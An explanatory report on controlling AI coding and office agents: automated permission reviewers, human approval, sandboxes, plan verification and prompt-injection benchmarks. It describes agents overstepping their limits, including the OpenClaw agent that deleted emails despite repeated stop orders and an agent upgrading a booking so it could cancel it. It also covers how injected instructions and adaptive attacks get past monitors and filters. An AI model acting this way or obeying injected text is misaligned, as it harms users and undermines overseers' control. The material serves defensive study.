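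### Automated reviewers and their mistakes

Many developers now rely on a model as their first reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this option as a preview in March. In August, Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that a later version starts in this mode on every plan.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second stage rechecks the action with written reasoning. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user.

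The second stage prevents many unnecessary blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. With both stages, these figures were 0.4% and 17%.

| What the reviewer had to judge | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
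| Real overreach from the company's sessions | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach because those actions came from real work. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes). The reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on the shared server. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

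The reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer through a tool result, and the agent's explanations can't influence the decision. The disadvantage is that the reviewer's input may not show where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular computing job, for example, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

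According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Codex's reviewer can read shortened tool results and run its own read-only checks. This gives it more information but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

AmPermBench (2026) tests whether reviewers can judge what a user has consented to. Its 128 tasks involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up files or branches of code. Each task lists what the agent may touch, so researchers can check whether an action exceeded its permission. Yan reports that when the requests were deliberately ambiguous, automated permission systems missed some of the actions that exceeded permission. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports a rerun of the tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, in which reviewers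 did better when they had a clear statement of what the user had authorised. An organisation can supply this statement in advance, for instance by naming the one folder that an agent may clean up.

To test the reviewer against attackers, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, design artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

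Trajectory Labs ran another test, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated reviewer switched on. With all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test shows little about how much the reviewer adds.

### Whether approval is a real safeguard

The main evidence against relying on human approval is the 13.6% catch rate and Yan's finding that people approved most of the overreach themselves. Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own settings, and the two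 groups may have been doing different work.

There is also good evidence in favor of human approval. In Yan's study, requiring approval for every action blocked more overreach than either alternative. Anthropic's March report describes automated review as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users also know what they meant, which the automated reviewer often gets wrong.

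Part of the disagreement is about whom to compare the model with. Anthropic aimed to match or beat an average user clicking through requests, and it appears to have succeeded. But none of these studies tested anyone like a finance manager who checks ten large refunds a week against the shop's records, so they don't show that a model is better than that kind of reviewer.

On this evidence, human approval is a poor defence against one dangerous command hidden among hundreds of routine ones. An automated reviewer, preferably with a sandbox, is the better choice there. Human approval seems more useful for a few important decisions that depend on what the organisation wants, if the approver has the time and information to make them.

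The approver also has to understand the request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read commands, yet within weeks they grew tired of approving them. For another product, Anthropic decided that office workers shouldn't have to judge commands, so it put the agent inside fixed limits instead.

Some actions shouldn't depend on either kind of reviewer. Claude Code's automated reviewer must never approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This is less convenient than an "ask" rule, but it prevents people from approving a leak with a careless click.

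### Remedies and the evidence for them

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. The agent can work freely on files in its project folder and needs approval only when it tries to reach something outside the sandbox. Similar reductions may be possible elsewhere, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by customers' agents.

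These figures don't show that people read the remaining requests more carefully. In Yan's study, people with automated review received 10 requests instead of 18 but approved slightly more of the overreach. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer requests save time and probably limit fatigue, but the remaining ones still need to be easier to judge.

An approval request could list the files a command will change instead of showing only the command. Wu and colleagues recommend this, but as a hypothesis for others to test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a working version, YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Both the user and the agent can see which files the agent has created, altered or deleted.

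Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the harmful changes remained on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. The eight reversals are good evidence that seeing effects helps agents correct themselves, but a tired user might still accept the harmful changes left on hold.

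Clear descriptions alone aren't enough. Yan's approval requests stated the amount, recipient or data involved in plain language, and people still approved many actions they hadn't asked for. Showing the user's original request next to the proposed action might help them notice additions such as a lounge pass, though Yan didn't test this.

YoloFS also lets users review all the changes together at the end of a session. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people think harder about one larger decision than about many small ones, but nobody tested whether users would notice dangerous steps planted in those plans. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The participants' preference doesn't show how many errors they would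 catch.

A group of payments needs approval before any money is sent. The shop could hold its ten large refunds until Friday and have the finance manager review them in one sitting. The manager might then notice that three claims have the same delivery address. The harness should still require a separate decision on each refund, because an "approve all" button would make it easy to approve refunds without checking them.

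**Better standing rules.** Yan suggests showing people examples of actions that an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, and proposing a narrower rule after they have approved similar actions several times. For a reversible action, the harness could also give the user a short countdown in which to cancel the action. Yan's study didn't test any of these ideas. Salerno and colleagues warn against basing a new rule on repeated approvals, because these may reflect tiredness or a deadline and a harness shouldn't treat them as evidence of what someone wants. The shop's finance manager should therefore write new rules at a quiet moment, rather than accept them from a pop-up during the weekly run.

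If the agent writes the approval request, a hijacked agent could describe a $2,500 refund as $250. The shop can avoid this by having the manager approve large refunds through a separate channel, such as the payment company's own app, which takes the amount and recipient directly from the pending payment. The agent should have no access to that app or to the manager's login. Similarly, YoloFS lets only the user make the agent's changes final.

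None of the user studies tested whether a separate channel helps people catch more errors. A separate channel protects the accuracy of what people see, but an inattentive manager can still approve a false claim. The payment app doesn't show why the customer wants the money, so the manager still needs to check the claim.

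## Making the agreed plan binding while the agent works

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue is director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, according to PC Gamer. The instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

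Yue said the same method had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more, and the instruction was lost in the process. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but compaction could remove that promise too, because it was also only text in a conversation.

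If the harness had held every deletion until Yue approved it, losing the instruction would have made no difference. The order to stop should go to the harness, which can refuse all further calls, rather than to the model as another message.

### How the work departs from the plan

An agent can depart from an approved plan even if it remembers every instruction. For example, it may call a tool in the plan with different arguments. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a flight from Paris to London and a hidden instruction to book one from London to New York. Both bookings use the same tool, so a plan that lists only tools would allow either. An agent may also add steps after a failure, while looking for another way to finish the job.

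Sometimes the facts change after a plan is approved. Suppose the shop's finance manager approves a refund on Wednesday, and a colleague refunds the same order by phone on Thursday. If the agent carries out the approved step on Friday, the customer gets the money twice.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes between checking an agent's work before, during and after execution. A check before execution needs a complete plan, a check during execution can't cover steps the agent hasn't proposed yet, and a check afterwards can't prevent harm. The refund plan needs all three, because whoever approves it on Wednesday can't foresee the phone call on Thursday.

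### Intercepting each call

The check during execution has to run outside the model and use a copy of the plan that the agent can't edit. *Interventions*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes five outcomes when a check intercepts a tool call. The examples here are from the refund plan.

| Outcome | What happens to the call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | It runs unchanged | Looking up an order |
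| Deny | It doesn't run | Refunding the same item twice |
| Guide | It doesn't run, and the model receives a reason and can try again | Requesting a refund before looking up the order |
| Confirm | It waits for a person | Refunding more than $167 |
| Transform | The harness alters it, then runs it | Removing a card number from a draft for staff |

Several checks can examine the same call in a fixed order. A denial ends the process immediately, so the shop should put quick, strict checks first. Any check that alters the call should run before the manager approves it, so that the manager sees the call that will run.

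If a check crashes, Strands Agents by default stops the agent's run with an error. Developers can choose instead to block the call, or to let it through as if the check had passed. Letting it through is reasonable for a check that only keeps a log, but not for one that guards payments. Developers can also supply the answer to an approval request in advance, so that the agent never pauses. Someone should confirm that large refunds haven't been approved in advance this way.

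Tallam proposes a broader design with five "planes", or layers. A reasoning plane makes one decision based on the request, the plan and what the agent has done so far. The other four planes enforce that decision using the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data. If any plane needed for an action can't do its part, the action doesn't go ahead.

In this design, the system can intervene when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, writes the arguments, carries out the action, receives the result or records what happened. The last chance to stop an action without having to undo anything is just before it takes effect. The system can pause, alter a call, ask someone with more authority, reduce the agent's permissions, wait for a condition or, where possible, roll back earlier steps.

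Tallam also deals with authority that passes from a person to one agent and then to another. If K₀ is the set of permissions that the person delegates and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets that each agent in the chain receives, the last agent can use only

K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

and only those permissions that haven't expired. Each agent can pass on fewer permissions than it has, but never more. The finance manager could therefore authorise one weekly run, and no agent involved could use that authority for something else or keep it until the following week. Tallam has tested the part of the software that makes decisions, but not the whole design with a working agent.

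### Tying an approval to one exact action

An approval should specify the exact action, because a general "refund allowed" could also permit other refunds. If the finance manager approves a $210 refund for order 4127, the approval should cover that order, those items, that amount and the original payment method. The harness can calculate a short code, called a hash, from these details and store it with the approval, then calculate it again before the payment. Changing even one digit of the order number would produce a different hash, and the harness would refuse the call.

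The approval should work only once, or the agent could mistakenly use it to pay twice. If the connection fails, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. The harness should check with the payment company before trying again, and attach the same unique reference to both attempts so that the company can recognise a repeat.

An approval should also expire, because the facts behind it may change. Approval for a refund might last a few hours. The harness should still check, immediately before the payment, that nobody else has refunded the order.

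A call can have the same arguments as the one approved and still do something different. If a manager approves "send draft 17" and the agent then edits the draft, the call still looks the same. The same problem arises when someone approves a command that runs a script and the script then changes. The hash therefore has to cover the content of the draft or script as well as its name.

### Looking for a route around the approver

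Before an agent starts work, a program can check whether any route through its plan skips a required approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose developers have laid out the possible steps as a graph, whose arrows show which step can follow which. The software reads the graph directly from four popular development kits.

To check the approvals, the software removes every step where a person decides from the graph, then finds which steps can still be reached from the start. If a sensitive tool is still reachable, there is a route that bypasses the approver, and the developer can see that route. Agentproof also finds dead ends, such as a branch that drafts a reply but never sends it. These checks took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

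Of 18 test workflows, 55% broke a rule requiring a human decision and 27% had structural faults. Xavier and colleagues built these workflows themselves, so the figures don't measure how common such mistakes are in practice. The basic approval check is also weak, because it only tests whether the graph contains a human step somewhere. An organisation needs the optional version, which checks every route to the tools it names.

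The graph shows which tool a step uses but not the amount. The shop's small refunds skip the manager on purpose, so the software would report a fault if large and small refunds used the same tool. The shop could avoid this by having two refund tools, with a fixed limit of $167 on the one that needs no approval. If the graph changes while the agent is working, someone has to run the check again.

### Soteria: checking the plan and then each call

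Blocking an agent's unsafe calls may not be enough for it to complete its task safely. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the finding rests on a single study.

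Soteria, which He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, developed at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake, tries to avoid this problem by giving the agent a checked plan to return to. A company first describes its tools and rules in a formal language. Each tool gets a contract, which states what must be true of its inputs and what it guarantees about its results. The rules cover sequences of calls. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only if nobody has flown any part of it:

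for every cancellation c, there is a flown-status check k such that k comes before c, k concerns the same reservation as c, and k confirms that no flights have been flown

A model drafts the contracts and rules, and people correct the draft. For each request, the model then writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. Dafny, a program that checks mathematical proofs about software, tests three things.

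**Tool contracts.** Every call must meet the tool's requirements. If Σ(s) is everything known when the plan reaches step s, g is the condition for taking a branch, and P(v) is what the tool requires of its inputs v, Dafny has to prove that

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

**Progress.** The agent must never get stuck halfway. If the branches leaving a step have conditions g₁ to gₙ, at least one must always hold:

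Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

A plan would fail this test if it had one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for those more than 24 hours old, because a booking exactly 24 hours old would fit neither.

Dafny follows every possible path through the plan, recording the calls made and where each value came from. The rules must hold on every path. If one path cancels a reservation without the flown-status check, Soteria rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the model.

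The model gets up to eight more attempts to fix a plan. It can also build plans from smaller procedures that Soteria has already checked, such as a standard cancellation. In one test, this raised the pass rate from 38 of 60 plans to 65 of 68. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the best one and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

A monitor then checks each call the agent proposes. It adds the call to the record of earlier ones and blocks it if the resulting sequence would break a rule. The agent sees the remaining steps of its plan and can look for a permitted way to continue. At the end of the task, the monitor checks whether the agent missed any required actions, such as reading a file back after writing it.

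In the normal mode, the agent must follow the rules, but the plan is only guidance. If a customer who asks for a cancellation also asks about another booking, the agent can look it up even though the plan doesn't mention it. In the strict mode, the plan must first pass every test, and the agent can then make only the calls the plan allows at each point. The strict mode suits the refund job better because every claim follows the same steps.

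He et al. tested the normal mode on 207 tasks with four models. No agent using Soteria broke a rule. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Best result without Soteria | With Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| 50 airline bookings | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| 114 retail orders | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| 43 jobs with files, documents and command lines | 11.6% | 18.6% |

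The plan seems to have both restrained the agent and helped it act. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail order and then passed the customer to a person instead of making the change. On the 43 computer jobs, though, the agent completed 30.2% without any protection, counting runs that broke rules, so it got some of the work done only because it ignored the rules.

The record of zero violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected some rules while reviewing the results. Checking plans in advance prevented few violations by itself. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, it reduced them from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor reduced them to zero. In five further runs with that model and fewer planning attempts, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8%. AgentSpec,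 which only checks calls as they happen, averaged 48.0%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Soteria is probably more than the shop needs for one unchanging plan, which a person can read in a few minutes. But its rules about sequences would be useful in the harness even without the proofs.

### What the agent hears after a refusal

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to turn a written security rule into a short program and a formal statement of what the program must do. Another program tries to prove that the two match. The approved program then checks each action as the agent works. The method doesn't require a plan in advance, so it also suits agents that choose one step at a time.

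Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a forbidden action. They tested agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash against four kinds of attack and averaged the results.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the problem and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
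| Block the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

A refusal should therefore come with a reason, but the harness must also block the call. An agent that only receives an explanation may go ahead anyway, as OpenClaw did with Yue's messages.

Formal verification contributed little to these results. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added verification. A model also has to extract the relevant details from each action and pass them to the approved code. If the model extracts the wrong recipient, even correct code will base its decision on that error.

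### Steps that nobody planned

Binding an agent strictly to its first plan can stop it from finishing ordinary work. Li and colleagues tested this with DRIFT, in which a model lists the expected tool calls and their permitted arguments before the agent reads anything from outside. If the agent later proposes a call that isn't on the list, DRIFT sorts it by what the tool does:

- If the tool only reads data, the call goes ahead.
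- If the tool changes data or affects someone outside, a model compares the call with the user's request. A call that fits goes ahead and becomes part of the plan.
- If the call doesn't fit, the user has to decide. In the experiments, this counted as a refusal.

On AgentDojo, an unprotected agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 63.6% of tasks without attacks, and 30.7% of attacks against it succeeded. With a fixed plan, these figures fell to 43.2% and 2.1%. Allowing changes to the plan raised task completion to 58.5% but let 5.4% of attacks through. Adding DRIFT's last component, which removes suspicious instructions from what the agent reads, cut successful attacks to 1.4%, with 57.3% of tasks completed.

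The fixed plan did worst on tasks with three or more steps. On AgentDyn, a test with more open-ended tasks, every defence performed poorly, including DRIFT, and CaMeL completed no tasks. These tests used an old, small model, but they suggest that an organisation should expect plans to change and decide in advance how to handle changes.

DRIFT's rule for reading is too permissive for the refund agent. Reading a payment record outside the plan changes nothing, but it gives the agent data that a later step could leak. DRIFT's middle rule also relies on a model to judge what the user wanted, and automated reviewers often get that wrong.

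When a step fails, the agent usually doesn't need a whole new plan. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated household robots. Its system rewrites only the unfinished part of the subtask that failed, then checks the new steps against what the robot has already done. It recovered as reliably as systems that replanned everything, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the model. An office agent could work the same way, and the person approving its revised plan would have less to read. But the harness should also recheck any later step that uses the result of a changed one.

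### Rules for a changed plan

An organisation can combine these ideas into three rules. A change can pass automatically if the approved plan already provides for it. Software can check a change that gives the agent no new authority. A person must approve any change that adds authority or removes a safeguard.

| Change | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Takes another branch of the approved plan | Lets it pass |
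| Repeats a failed read with the same inputs | Lets it pass, up to a set number of times |
| Leaves a case for staff | Lets it pass |
| Adds or reorders steps, with the same tools, data, recipients and risk ratings | Checks the whole plan again, including completed steps |
| Adds a tool, login, recipient or type of data, or raises a risk rating | Requires new approval of the plan |
| Changes an action that a person approved individually | Requires new approval of that action |
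| Removes a check or an approval | Requires new approval of the plan |
| Breaks a "never" rule | Refuses |

The check has to include completed steps because steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Removing a step needs as much scrutiny as adding one. A plan without the refund-status check is shorter and uses fewer tools, but the agent could refund customers twice.

### When the order lookup fails

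Suppose the order lookup fails for order 4127 during the weekly run, even after the harness retries it three times. The agent then asks for the old SQL tool back so it can read the order directly from the live database. Agents in the ToolPrivBench tests also turned to more powerful tools after ordinary ones failed.

This change would add a tool and a login and raise the rating of step 2 from low to high, so it needs new approval. The harness refuses the call and returns a message that the lookup is unavailable and the agent should leave the claim for staff. The agent moves on to the next claim. Even if it calls the SQL tool, the call fails because the shop has removed the tool and withdrawn its login.

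The harness should send the request to whoever maintains the plan, to review after the run, rather than to the finance manager during it. The manager would see a plausible explanation and a queue of waiting customers, and might agree without knowing what the SQL tool can do. The maintainer may find that the lookup only needs repairing. If the agent does need more information, a developer can add another fixed, read-only query, and the manager can approve the revised plan before the next run.

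The agent might instead suggest skipping the lookup and paying the refund straight away. A rule like Soteria's prevents this:

for every refund r, there is a successful order lookup k such that k comes before r and k concerns the same order as r

If the shop has already approved a tool that lists a customer's recent orders, the agent can use it as another branch of the plan, but the agent still has to look up the individual order before paying.

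If the lookup fails for every claim, the harness should pause the run until the lookup works again, because leaving 200 claims for staff would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The manager will need to reconfirm any approvals for large refunds that have expired by then.

### What formal checks can't cover

A proof shows that a plan follows the written rules, but the rules may be wrong. In one test by He and colleagues, an unprotected agent upgraded a passenger to business class to make an ineligible reservation qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The airline's policy didn't permit this, but the formal cancellation rule in Soteria accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class. That rule alone therefore doesn't seem to stop an agent that upgrades a passenger, looks up the reservation again and cancels it.

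Translating rules into formal language can also introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Models may have improved since. A mistranslated rule is particularly dangerous because the proof will still succeed, so someone who knows the business should read each rule and try to think of a bad case it would allow.

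A tool's contract may also be wrong. For example, if a payment tool emails a receipt but its contract omits this, a proof won't account for the email. Soteria compares each result with the contract and stops if they disagree, but by then the tool has already run. It also can't detect an effect that doesn't appear in the result.

Steps that a model carries out are even harder to describe. *Lean4Agent* (2026) presents a way to prove that an agent's steps fit together, but it assumes that each step a model carries out produces the output described for it. A proof can therefore show that the refund agent correctly handles every permitted reason for a claim, but not that the quarantined model chose the right reason.

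## Testing whether the constraints work and what they cost

The shop has to test whether its mail login still permits deletion and how many honest customers now have to wait for staff to handle their claims. A proof can't establish either, and the two need separate measurements.

### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | What the shop counts | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
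| Tasks completed | Claims that the agent handles correctly | The agent may also have done harm along the way |
| Risky tools exposed | Medium- and high-risk tools that the agent can use at each step | The one tool left may be the one an attacker wants |
| Harmful actions executed | Forbidden actions that took effect | A harness that refuses everything scores a perfect zero |
| Over-blocking | Needed steps that the harness refused | A harness with no limits also scores zero |
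| Approval requests per task | Times the agent stops to ask a person | The number also falls if the agent gives up early |
| Delay | Time from the claim to the result | An instant refusal looks fast, and an average hides a few very long waits |

An acceptable average completion rate can also hide over-blocking. Iyer and Babu define the over-block rate as the share of tasks needing authorisation that fail because the harness never offered a tool they legitimately needed. With the risk penalty set too low, their harness stopped every injection and the agent completed 89% of all tasks, but the over-block rate was 50%.

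Counting exposed tools has a similar weakness, because a tool that updates a calendar entry counts the same as one that transfers money. Iyer and Babu therefore report a second figure in which each high-risk tool counts four times as much as a medium-risk one.

The number of harmful actions depends on what counts as harm. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that this excludes a transfer to the wrong account, even if the agent was trying to obey the attacker. The shop should record blocked and failed attempts separately, because they show that an attacker misled the agent even when no money left the account.

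Researchers often leave approval requests and delay out of their tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test protocol that includes both, along with successful attacks and the share of an unprotected agent's useful work that the protected agent can still do.

### Harm and finished work in the same run

Reporting harm beside completed work prevents the most obvious mistake, which is to praise a harness for blocking attacks when it has blocked the job as well. But two separate averages still leave a gap. Let U be the share of runs in which the agent completes the task, and A the share in which it does harm. The share S in which it completes the task without doing harm can be anywhere in this range:

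max(0, U − A) ≤ S ≤ min(U, 1 − A)

Suppose the refund agent completes 80% of test claims and does harm in 20%. The share it completes without harm could be anywhere from 60%, if all the harm happens in runs that complete the claim, to 80%, if it all happens in runs that fail.

AgentDojo's standard results don't answer this question. According to *SecOPD* (2026), they give the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack and the share of attacks that succeed, and the same run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker. The shop should instead sort each run into one of four groups: completed safely, completed with harm, failed safely or failed with harm.

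### What current benchmarks found

Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 score harm and task completion separately for each run. In both, agents often completed the task and also caused harm.

In *HarnessRisk* (August 2026), Bai, Duan and colleagues built 128 cases in which an agent encounters a malicious instruction while doing an ordinary job, for example in a setup guide or an email. The cases cover six phases of an agent's use, from configuring the harness to recovering from an incident. The researchers tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses, running every case three times.

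Depending on the combination, the agents completed 75.0–97.6% of the tasks, and 12.6–80.9% of the attacks succeeded. On the OpenClaw harness, 59% of runs finished the user's task but also carried out the attack or left a lasting trace of it, such as a changed setting. The figures were 43% for Hermes and 38% for Nanobot.

The harness greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. With the model GLM-5.2, 54.7% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 12.6% on Nanobot. MiniMax M3's output on OpenClaw included a warning about a concrete risk in 97.9% of runs, yet 31.2% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the agent's output therefore doesn't show that the agent avoided the danger.

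On all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often while the agent was configuring the harness. The attacker typically changed a security setting as part of a job the user had authorised. This is a good reason to deny the refund agent access to its own permissions and settings. GPT-5.4 judged the results, and its verdicts on attack success matched those of fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample, so small differences between combinations may not mean much.

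*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, July 2026) reported a larger test, with 328 cases based on 76 office tasks. It ran every case with each combination of four harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and five models, for 6,560 runs. The agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of the runs and completed the task in 93.7%. They did both in 66.2%, so someone who checked only the finished document would have missed nearly all the unsafe behaviour.

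Some runs were probably safe only because the agent never opened the file that contained the attack, so they show little about its defences. After excluding such runs and those without enough evidence for a verdict, Zhou and colleagues classed 75.8% of the rest as unsafe.

The rate of unsafe behaviour also depended on how the attack reached the agent. By the same measure, hidden instructions led to unsafe behaviour in 98.7% of runs when they came in a downloaded skill and 46.5% when they came through an outside tool service. If the shop tests only with malicious emails, it could therefore underestimate the risk from its other sources.

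These two benchmarks show how badly agents can behave with ordinary harnesses, but they don't measure how well the four changes work. Zhou and colleagues added no defences and automated the responses to permission requests, so their results don't show what an attentive approver would have stopped. They also counted failed attempts at forbidden actions as unsafe, so their 68.0% isn't directly comparable with the figures from HarnessRisk.

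AgentDojo is still the most common test of defences. Version 1.2.1 pairs 97 user tasks with attacks to make 949 cases across office, banking, travel and Slack settings. Other accounts describe 629 cases, so two AgentDojo scores may not come from the same test.

AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly easy to protect. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues, who developed FIDES, counted far more tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads, so they evidently used a broader definition. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A defence can therefore make the agent ignore every outside instruction with very little effect on how many tasks it completes.

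At the other extreme, all 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require replanning and include at least one helpful outside instruction. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. Most real jobs probably fall in between. The refund job is closer to AgentDojo because its steps hardly change.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attack text written in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) imitated this by having a model repeatedly rewrite planted instructions based only on how often earlier versions had worked. They tried this attack on ten defences and five models.

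Many defences did much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. PIGuard, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent close to zero, only Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, remained effective against adaptive attacks.

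This is to be expected, because rewording a message can get it past a filter but can't change an enforced limit. Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user hadn't specified what action to take, for instance when they told the agent to follow any instructions in a message.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but newer ones are still vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 attempts, and 66% when the attacker had the largest budget. A shop that anyone can email should assume some attackers will keep trying.

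A failed attack doesn't prove that a defense works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist injection, describes attacking the trained models with an adaptive tool. In most cases the tool never achieved a first success to learn from. The researchers declined to count this as evidence of robustness, since a better tool might have succeeded.

### Comparing the main systems

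The table shows results for systems described earlier. Unless marked otherwise, the first figure in each cell is for an unprotected agent and the second is for a protected one.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | Its designers' own 182 tasks, with a simple program as the agent | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
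| DRIFT | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50%, averaged over four settings |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 0% with label checks | 53.0% → 29.0% when the label checks were switched on |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, extended to several agents | 12.9% → 0.2% | None on AgentDyn, a separate test |
| Soteria | 50 airline bookings, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not an attack test; no rules broken | 56.0% → 88.0% without breaking a rule, compared with the best alternative |

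The systems can't be reliably ranked by these figures. The teams used different models, and any defence looks more effective on a model that is easy to hijack. They also counted attacks differently; Costa and colleagues, for example, excluded some that AgentDojo had scored as successful. In several cases, the people who designed the system also wrote its policies or the tasks.

Tool names can affect benchmark scores. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that adding threatening words to tool names changed attack success considerably on the ASB and MCPTox benchmarks but only slightly on AgentDojo.

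AgentDyn compares defences more fairly by running several on the same tasks. Agents using CaMeL, DRIFT or AgentDojo's tool filter completed much less useful work, because these defences depend heavily on the first plan. Agents using Progent also completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. AgentDyn offers about 33 tools per task, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, which made it harder for the model to write accurate policies. Filters such as PIGuard removed helpful instructions along with malicious ones, and the agents completed almost no tasks.

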